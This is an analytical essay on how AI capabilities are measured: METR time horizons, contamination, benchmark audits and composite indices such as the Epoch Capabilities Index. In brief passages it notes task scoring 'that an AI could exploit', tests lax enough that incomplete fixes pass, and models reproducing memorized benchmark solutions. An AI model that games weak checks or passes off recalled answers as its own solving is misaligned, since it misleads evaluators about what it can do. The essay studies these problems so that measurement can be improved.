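Like an error in the human times, exposure distorts the doubling time only if it affects some AIs more than others. It likely does, because exposure varies with task length. The evidence on GPT-2 and GPT-3 comes from SWAA, which is almost entirely private. The horizons of recent AIs are based on HCAST and RE-Bench, where exposure is more common, so it would lengthen those horizons and make progress look faster.

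Exposure also grows over time. A solution posted in 2024 can't have helped the first GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but it may have helped any AI trained since. abstractapplic suspects this creates a bias, because later training sets can only contain more of the tasks. A task's label should therefore include the date the task became public, so researchers can work out which AIs might have seen it.

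Having seen the solutions could greatly raise an AI's measured horizon at the top of the scale. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and five of them are the public RE-Bench problems. Suppose an AI would pass half of the 31 without having seen any solutions, but passes five more because it has seen them. Its success rate on these long tasks rises by 16 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, that would roughly triple the horizon implied by those tasks, although the shorter tasks in the pool would make the overall estimate rise somewhat less.

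### Refitting the horizons without public tasks

METR tested for this by removing the 34 public tasks and refitting the curves. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent AIs did somewhat worse.

To find the cause, METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the only six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not passed on every run.

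| Public task | Suite | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Training GPT-2 as a chatbot | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Programming contests in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling-law experiment | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

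The gains on the four RE-Bench problems together equal about three extra tasks passed in a pool of 228. Opus 4.6 passed almost every run on these problems, but its fitted curve predicts a success rate of about 56% on eight-hour tasks.

When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's simple checks also found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench material. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization problems like these, including those in Anthropic's evaluation of the model. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a time horizon.

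That explanation is plausible, but the refit can't confirm it. Every RE-Bench problem is public, so removing the public tasks also removes all of the pool's open-ended machine-learning research problems. A 40% drop could result from leaked answers or from a real strength in this kind of work. To tell these causes apart, METR would need private problems of the same type, length and scoring. The other AIs' results are some evidence against widespread memorization, as is Opus 4.6's failure on every attempt at the public HCAST task.

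The choice of tasks still affects the headline number. When METR uses only private tasks and corrects for noise in the human times, its estimate for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the published figure and at the lower end of that figure's interval.

### The contributor's forecast for 2039

In May 2025, abstractapplic tried a stricter filter, keeping only the 32 fully private HCAST tasks out of the 170 in TH1, to extrapolate when AIs would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks. On the full pool, abstractapplic's version of the trend reached that point before 2030. On the private tasks alone, it reached it in mid-2039, or in mid-2032 using only AIs since GPT-4o.

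Kinniment replied that METR would have to rethink its task suite and analysis if privacy really mattered this much. She guessed that the filter had mostly removed the easiest tasks. abstractapplic had dropped everything outside HCAST, including SWAA, although SWAA was private too. The oldest AIs have no measurable horizon without SWAA, so this left about two years of data instead of six.

Kwa estimated that cutting 170 tasks to 32 makes the error bars √(170/32) ≈ 2.3 times wider, and that covering a third of the period makes the error in the slope three times larger, for a combined factor of about 6.9. When Kwa also left out SWAA and RE-Bench and used the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for when an AI would reach a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

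After putting SWAA back, abstractapplic corrected the forecasts to mid-2030 for the full trend and mid-2029 for the trend since GPT-4o. These are about half a year and two years later, respectively, than the forecasts without the privacy filter. Kwa's refit on the same kind of pool gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, compared with seven in the paper. The 2039 forecast therefore came mostly from removing SWAA. The corrected results don't suggest serious contamination, but there are too few tasks to rule out a moderate amount.

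Using tasks that have never left an organization avoids the risk that AIs saw them in training. Kwa and colleagues used unpublished code issues to compare contractors with maintainers. AIs did about as well on these issues as the pooled curves predicted from the contractors' times, which is mildly reassuring, though the sample was tiny.

### Training on the same kinds of task

Keeping tasks secret doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. HCAST's documentation describes the topic of each task, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer could use these descriptions to generate practice problems or buy them from a data vendor. According to the post, only 14 tasks in the original pool took between one and four hours, the range that contained the best horizons of 2025, and most HCAST tasks of about that length involve cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering.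 With so few tasks, passing one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

Developers have commercial reasons to train AIs for these fields, and the post cites OpenAI's stated focus on them for its Codex coding models. It doesn't accuse developers of doing so to improve their place on METR's chart. One of the METR paper's authors disagreed with parts of the post but ranked the limited number and distribution of tasks among the top reasons people misread time horizons.

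Training on similar tasks is a different problem from contamination. An AI that has practised on thousands of other security contests may really be able to solve the ones in the pool, but it may not have improved as much at work it hasn't practised. Refitting on private tasks alone can't detect this, because the practice helps on private and public tasks alike.

Automatic scoring makes the overlap more likely because developers can use the same kind of scoring to train AIs by reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need for mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks. These points suggest that the tasks easiest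 to put in a pool are also the easiest to train for. In METR's November 2026 update, AIs did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is consistent with this.

### Tasks chosen because AIs fail them

A benchmark's purpose can bias its tasks before any AI has seen them. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam kept problems that the best language models of their day did badly on. This method, adversarial filtering, makes a benchmark last longer, but it distorts comparisons between AIs.

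Suppose two equally able AIs each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. They both fail the same 300, and each fails another 100 that the other gets right. If the test's designers keep only the 400 questions that the first AI failed, the first AI scores 0% and the second scores 25%. If the second AI came out a year later, the difference would look like an improvement in capability.

Filtering also makes people look better compared with AIs, because the designers removed questions that AIs could answer but did not check whether people found the remaining ones any harder. In a time-horizon pool, a filtered ten-minute task would count as an ordinary ten-minute task. AIs from the time of the filtering would get horizons that were too short, and later AIs would seem to improve faster than they really did.

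HCAST was not designed to be as difficult as possible, and the SWAA tasks were written by people who had not seen AI results, which is an advantage for measuring a trend. METR had someone complete each task at least once, sometimes outside the timed conditions, so the suites favor tasks that people can finish. This check also guards against tasks that are impossible as written, a common fault in other benchmarks.

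### What audits found in other benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues, chosen from 1,699 after three experts had reviewed each one. The AI has to fix the code so that it passes hidden tests, which usually come from the project developers' own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

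The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. But the audit found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives a lower, earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. An AI that solved everything except the 82 faulty problems would score about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

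OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other AIs, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI did not measure how much this raised the AIs' scores.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software involved, had added this parameter in a later version. When a task leaves out information needed to pass, an AI that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that relies on reasoning alone.

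OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the rest.

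Some faults make tasks too easy. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

OpenAI traces the faults to where the tasks came from. Developers wrote the issues and tests to collaborate with each other, often in long discussions, and they designed the tests to check one particular change rather than judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing AIs.

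Purpose-written, private tasks can also be faulty, as FrontierMath shows. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, nearly all of which are unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page. Keeping problems private limits contamination, but it also means few outsiders can spot mistakes.

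OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems, so the benchmark is less private for OpenAI than for other developers. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a provenance record that only labels the benchmark "private" is incomplete, because readers need to know about this access when they compare OpenAI's AIs with others.

METR's own pool needed repairs on a similar scale. In the move to TH1.1, METR removed or redefined 55 of the 170 original tasks, about a third. It says the usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and scoring that an AI could exploit. Not all of these faults would have changed a result. But if a tenth of the tasks at every length were impossible, an AI would have to pass 56% of the sound tasks to reach 50% overall. With a slope of 0.6, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50% would then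 come out about 30% too short.

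## What happens when whole benchmarks are combined into an index?

An index built from whole benchmarks includes the faulty and leaked tasks in each of them. Its builders can rarely remove those tasks, because for many benchmarks they have only each AI's total score. They also have to combine totals measured in different units, so the result depends on how they combine them as well as on which benchmarks they include.

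### The plain average

The simplest method is to average an AI's percentage scores across the benchmarks. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, is a weighted average, so some benchmarks count for more than others. Version 4.0 combined ten benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

A plain average gives a percentage point the same value on every benchmark, so going from 85% to 95% on school arithmetic counts as much as going from 5% to 15% on research mathematics. Equal weights also don't give benchmarks equal influence on the ranking. If AIs score anywhere from 20% to 90% on one test but all score between 80% and 85% on another, the first test largely determines the ranking.

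Averages can also mislead when scores are missing. Suppose one AI scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while another scores 80% on the easy test and never takes the hard one. Their averages are 60% and 80%, so the second AI looks better even though it scored lower on the only test they both took. Artificial Analysis avoids this by giving AIs the same set of tests, but it has to replace tests as AIs master them.

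For version 4.1, in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to tasks that take an AI many steps. For version 4.2, in September, it added two tests, dropped the saturated science benchmark GPQA Diamond and gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions. For version 4.3, it adopted a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and replaced a banking test with one on automating business processes.

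Each of these changes is reasonable, but together they mean that scores from different versions can't be compared directly. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with a score of 51. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave the much newer Claude Opus 5 the same score, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 53. Plotting the top scores on one chart would suggest that the best AIs had improved by two points.

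If ten tests have equal weight, an AI that scores 95% on a saturated one and averages 50% on the other nine has an overall average of 54.5%. Replacing the saturated test with a new one on which the AI scores 30% lowers the average to 48%, although the AI hasn't changed. Scores from the same version of the index remain comparable, so GPT-6 Astra's 53 can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 47. The index has since moved to version 5.0, whose category weights Raschka uses in a gallery of AI models.

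### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A different approach is to estimate how hard each benchmark is and allow for that when scoring the AIs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. An AI whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

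A benchmark's slope depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If an AI's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates AIs of similar capability better, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range of capability.

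Like other item response theory scales, this one has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130.

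According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks. The *FAQ* explains that Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also includes older, easier ones to cover weaker AIs. Scores must run from 0 to 1, which rules out rankings based on head-to-head contests. An AI needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because results near the extremes reveal little about its level.

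Most AIs have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores out of a possible 6,802 for 179 AIs and 38 benchmarks. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each AI.

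### Linking tests that few AIs share

With so many scores missing, the index depends on AIs that have taken more than one test. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and one AI scores 0.88 on A and 0.12 on B. Reversing the logistic function gives

C − D(A) = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.0
C − D(B) = ln(0.12/0.88) ≈ −2.0

so B is about 4.0 units harder than A. Now take an AI that scores 0.5 on A and has never taken B, and another that scores 0.5 on B and has never taken A. Each has a capability equal to the difficulty of its own test, so the second is 4.0 units more capable, even though the two have no test in common. The formula predicts that the stronger one would score 98% on A and the weaker one 2% on B, and anyone with access to the AIs could check this.

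An error in a linking score changes where other AIs are placed on the scale. If the linking AI had seen some of A's questions in training and scored 0.95 instead of 0.88, the estimated gap between the tests would be 4.9. Every AI placed through B would then be nearly one unit further from those placed through A.

The estimated distance between the tests also depends on their slopes. If B's slope were 0.5, the original scores would put the tests 6.0 units apart instead of 4.0. The method can't estimate a slope from one linking AI, so it needs several AIs at different levels on each test.

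Links between real benchmarks are often weaker than the one in this example. In an Epoch AI table covering three mathematics benchmarks, no AI has scores on both GSM8K, the easiest, and FrontierMath, the hardest. The two are linked through OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for strong high-school students. Five AIs in the table took both GSM8K and the mock AIME. The last column shows how far apart each AI's scores would place those two tests if both slopes were 1.

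| AI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Implied gap in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | 4.7 |

All five did very well on one test and almost completely failed the other, and at either extreme a difference of a point or two changes the implied gap a lot. If the first GPT-4 had scored 2% on the mock AIME instead of 1%, its implied gap would have been 6.3. The full index is less sensitive to such differences because benchmarks of intermediate difficulty also connect the two tests. But the hardest benchmarks always have this problem when they are new. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, since hardly any AI had yet done well on them.

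The benchmarks in Anthropic's internal version of the index are probably weakly linked too. *Epoch AI*, an outside summary, reports that Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added its own benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 AIs, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores from Anthropic's version aren't directly comparable with those from the public index.

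If the connecting AIs are mainly Anthropic's own, their peculiarities would affect the estimated difficulty of the internal tests. For example, if the Claude models that took an internal coding test were better at coding than at other things, the test would look too easy. Outsiders can't check for this without the internal scores.

### Which benchmarks count most

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Each half would add its own set of scores to the sum that the method minimizes, even though the questions would be the same as before.

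The same thing happens when researchers build several benchmarks for one skill. Three of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself for the 2025 paper were mathematics tests. METR reduces the weight of each task in a large family for this reason, but Epoch AI does not describe any such correction for similar benchmarks. The mix of skills in the index therefore depends partly on what benchmark builders find interesting or easy to score.

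Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to calculate a separate cyber index. If all 34 had been added to the 41 benchmarks now in the general index, they would have made up 45% of the total. Neither the current share nor 45% reflects a considered judgment of how much cybersecurity matters to general capability.

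The current version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and gives less influence to benchmarks whose scores depart from the overall pattern. This is sensible if the departures are errors, but a benchmark may also depart from the pattern because it measures a skill that the others miss.

Total scores also hide which questions each AI solved. If two AIs both score 50%, the index treats their results as identical, even if they solved largely different questions. Ho and colleagues would have preferred results for individual questions, but these aren't available for many benchmarks. Using totals let them include more subjects and a wider range of difficulty.

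Developers can also influence which scores are available by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Training aimed at particular benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this training. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind proprietary ones.

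Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing nine benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported with ten they hadn't, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities averaged 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which corresponds to two to three months of progress by the leading AIs. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. The test also averages over AIs, so it could miss a single developer that trained heavily for benchmarks.

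### One general ability or several?

A single capability score makes sense only if AIs that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and they mostly do. Ho and colleagues' formula explains 81% of the variation in results on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse on SWE-bench Verified.

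Ho and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of nearly the same data. Burnham used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between scores, and found that two were enough. The first closely matches the general capability in the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because AIs that rank high on it are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are. Earlier work by Ruan and colleagues also found that a few dimensions captured most differences between language models.

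The strong first dimension is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems. If we tested children aged six to 16 on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, the results would all be correlated because older children do better at all three. Newer AIs usually have more computing power and better training, which also raises most scores at once. A general factor can therefore describe progress from 2023 to 2025 very well and still be a poor guide to choosing between two AIs released in the same month.

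Epoch AI's indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are more useful for such choices. An AI with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical AI with a general index of 160. These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at coding, though, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

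### How stable are the results?

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading AIs rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They then repeated the fit 100 times, dropping a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also made little difference.

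This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend. But every random selection came from the same 38 benchmarks, so the check, like METR's resampling of its tasks, can't show what would happen to the trend if the pool contained many tests of other abilities, such as long-term planning or physical work.

Changing the period had a larger effect. The main analysis starts in 2023, and adding earlier results lowered the rate to 0.42 units a year. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of the team explains that data from before 2023 are sparse and the noisy estimates could be misleading. With those data included, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was only about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about one unit, although many users had the impression that the earlier step was larger.

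Ho and colleagues also tested for a change in the rate and found that it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. But when they ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further study. METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, which supports the finding, although both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score.

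The spacing of the scale depends on assuming an S-shaped curve, and the data barely test that assumption. Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. With the S-curve, going from 88% to 95% takes more than twice as much capability as going from 50% to 60%, but with the straight line, the first step takes less capability than the second. In the example of benchmarks A and B, the inflated score widens the gap by 24% with the S-curve and by 9% with the straight line. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive at any level, but this holds only if the S-curve is right.

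Individual scores also move when Epoch AI adds data, because it estimates all the values together, though it says they may shift only slightly. In the earlier table with 147 AIs, o3 scored about 144, nearly six points behind GPT-5. In an Epoch AI table from 2026, o3 scores 147, three points behind. The new 90% interval for o3, from 145.3 to 148.5, doesn't include the old estimate. The change of statistical method and new benchmarks may have contributed. The three-point rise equals two to three months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, so it hardly affects the long-run trend, but it halves the measured gap between o3 and GPT-5.

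### Choosing the weights on purpose

Both kinds of index leave open how much each test ought to count. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, start from the fact that developers respond to benchmarks. In their model, a designer publishes the weights and a developer then puts its effort where the score rises most cheaply. The designer wants this effort to do as much good as possible, after subtracting its cost and the risk that it fails. For a single test item, the best weight is

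v = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the variance in results that effort doesn't control, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. With w = 10 and x and r both equal to 1, an item with a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 8, and one with a variance of 4 gets a weight of 2. A matrix version of the formula allows for effort that improves several items at once.

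Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients for a collection of common multiple-choice benchmarks. To estimate value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. They then had a language model match test items to types of work. Weighted by strength, only 6% of the matches were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance. For every mathematics item, at least one general-knowledge item scored better on the workers' preferences.

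To measure ease of improvement, they compared versions of a small model with different amounts of training. Fine-tuning on example answers was the easiest way to improve half of the items, reinforcement learning was easiest for 35%, and more initial training on text was easiest for 14%. An equal-weight average would therefore reward developers mainly for fine-tuning. To measure variance, they compared copies of another small model whose training differed only in its random starting point. After allowing for difficulty, results varied about three times as much on HellaSwag as on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. This may be because HellaSwag's wrong answers were chosen to look plausible, so a small change in the model can change its answer.

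The models had 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far fewer than leading AIs. The survey covered only workers, not other people affected by AI. Haupt and colleagues didn't calculate a full set of weights.

Their formula also answers a different question from the one Epoch AI and METR ask. It gives little weight to a valuable skill that developers can't easily improve, because rewarding it would achieve little. But someone tracking progress needs to know when a valuable skill isn't improving, and an index with these weights would largely hide that. When the aim is to measure, it makes sense to weight a test by its value and measurement noise, but not by how easily developers can improve the skill it tests.

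### Wider coverage or a readable unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers far more subjects than METR's time horizon and costs much less to produce. It reuses existing results, and the original version took seconds to fit, whereas METR has to pay people to do long tasks under timed conditions. Unlike the time horizon, though, the index has no unit that people can interpret. Epoch AI says that a single value is meaningless until it is compared with another. It publishes curves that convert a value into expected scores on particular benchmarks, but readers still have to know what those scores mean.

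Ho and colleagues also converted their scale into time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They fitted this conversion to about 60% of the AIs that METR had measured and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. A change of 0.1 units in capability changes the predicted horizon by about 45%, and their ten best AIs were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the conversion can't rank leading AIs reliably.

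The formula's errors also depend on who made the AI. The table applies it to Ho and colleagues' capability estimates and compares the results with METR's horizons on its original task pool.

| AI | Capability | Predicted horizon | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 min | 18 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 min | 29 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
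| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

METR's horizons for the four Claude models are 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as predicted, while those for the three OpenAI models are 13% to 24% shorter than predicted. For example, Claude Opus 4 and o1 score almost the same on the index, but Claude Opus 4's METR horizon is more than twice as long. The two measures may have used different reasoning settings for some of the seven models, and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus don't differ by developer in this way. But the pattern is what Burnham's second dimension would produce, since METR's tasks are mostly software work and the index also covers mathematics and vision.

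## How can one judge whether pooled tasks represent real work?

Tasks can only be representative of a particular kind of work. People interpret METR's time horizon as measuring AI capability in programming at a software company, in AI research, or in office work generally. Its 228 tasks could represent one of these fairly well and another very badly. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask before trusting a time horizon. The first is whether the tasks are representative, so that an AI that solves them is "capable" in the intended sense.

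### A target and a list to draw from

Pollsters who want to know what the adults in a town think can pick names at random from a list such as the electoral register. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so a few hundred interviews give a good estimate for the whole town. If they instead interview people outside the railway station, ten thousand interviews give a precise estimate only for people who use the station. Extra interviews reduce random error but don't correct for how station users differ from everyone else.

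METR had no list of software tasks to draw from. Before January 2026, it had described its principles for choosing tasks in several places, including the 2025 paper and a call for outsiders to submit tasks. Such principles can help people write good tasks, but they don't determine how many tasks of each kind the pool should contain. After enlarging its pool in January 2026 without rigid selection criteria, METR said the process had highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

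In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that the task distribution is "not super well-defined", so reasonable people could extend it to longer tasks in different ways and get quite different trends. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A time horizon of three years could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person. He also acknowledges a possible selection bias, because METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that AIs can't do yet but might manage in one or two years.

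The weights in the calculation also determine what the result describes. If every task has equal weight, it describes a task drawn at random from the pool, and if every family has equal weight, it describes a randomly drawn family. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's square-root weights as an intermediate choice. None of the three schemes reflects how often each kind of task comes up at work.

### What METR's tasks leave out

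Kwa and colleagues name five ways in which the tasks in all three suites differ from real ones:

1. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.
2. No task involves other agents, so the AI never has to coordinate with anyone, compete, or predict what someone else will do.
3. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
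4. Few tasks punish a single mistake, as chess does when one blunder loses the game. This is partly because such tasks would make it more expensive to time people.
5. The surroundings usually stay the same unless the AI changes them, whereas in a real project a colleague might edit the same code that afternoon.

These differences probably make the tasks easier for AIs, but they also make them easier for people. A time horizon compares AIs with people, so it would be too long only if the missing features hurt AI performance more than they slow people down.

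Kwa and colleagues gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score. Two contractors and a researcher checked for 16 features that might make real work harder, such as novelty, a limited resource or real-time coordination, and each feature added one point. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. For comparison, Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

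On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. So if an AI passes half of the tasks of a given length and average messiness, it should pass about a quarter of those that are three points messier. At a messiness score of 9, it would pass only 3%, and at 15 the predicted success rate would be negative. This linear trend therefore can't extend to tasks as messy as writing a research paper, and the pool has no tasks messy enough to show what happens there.

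The estimate may also exaggerate the effect of messiness. Kwa and colleagues looked for features that seemed to matter for AI performance, so their list partly reflects what AIs found difficult in early 2025. They warn that adjustments based on the list may work less well for AIs released much earlier or later. The pool also has very few short messy tasks, which makes it harder to separate the effects of messiness and length.

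AIs did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar pace. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the pool. If this continued, AIs would still reach a given success rate on messier work, but later. With a slope of 0.86, a drop in success rate from 50% to 26% divides the horizon by about 3.4. This amounts to a delay of about a year if horizons double every seven months, or about seven months if they double every four.

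Witkin puts more weight on the level, pointing out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are the most realistic. The AIs in that comparison date from 2023 to the first half of 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. It also can't apply to the messier tasks shorter than an hour, since a 40-point rise would put the best AIs above 30%. It presumably reflects the longer tasks or an earlier version of the data.

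A commenter under Witkin's article replied that the graph clearly contains some signal and that the useful question is how far it generalizes. The commenter thought METR's later work had probably disproved some critics' prediction that the exponential trend would not extend beyond software. Witkin can be right about the level and the commenter about the trend. But neither half of the pool resembles the messiest real work, so similar trends in the two halves are only weak evidence about a job in which most tasks would score 10 or more for messiness.

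### Time horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR published a study of nine benchmarks from several domains. For many of them, METR had only each AI's overall score. In those cases, it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks, and looked for the time horizon that would produce the AI's score.

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take people 10 minutes and the other half take 160 minutes. An AI that scores 50% has a horizon of 40 minutes, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, whatever the slope. If it scores 80%, the horizon is about 5.4 hours with METR's average slope, but only 3.4 hours with a slope twice as steep. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, METR found that the real slope was much steeper than the assumed one, so the shortcut overstated the horizons of the best AIs.

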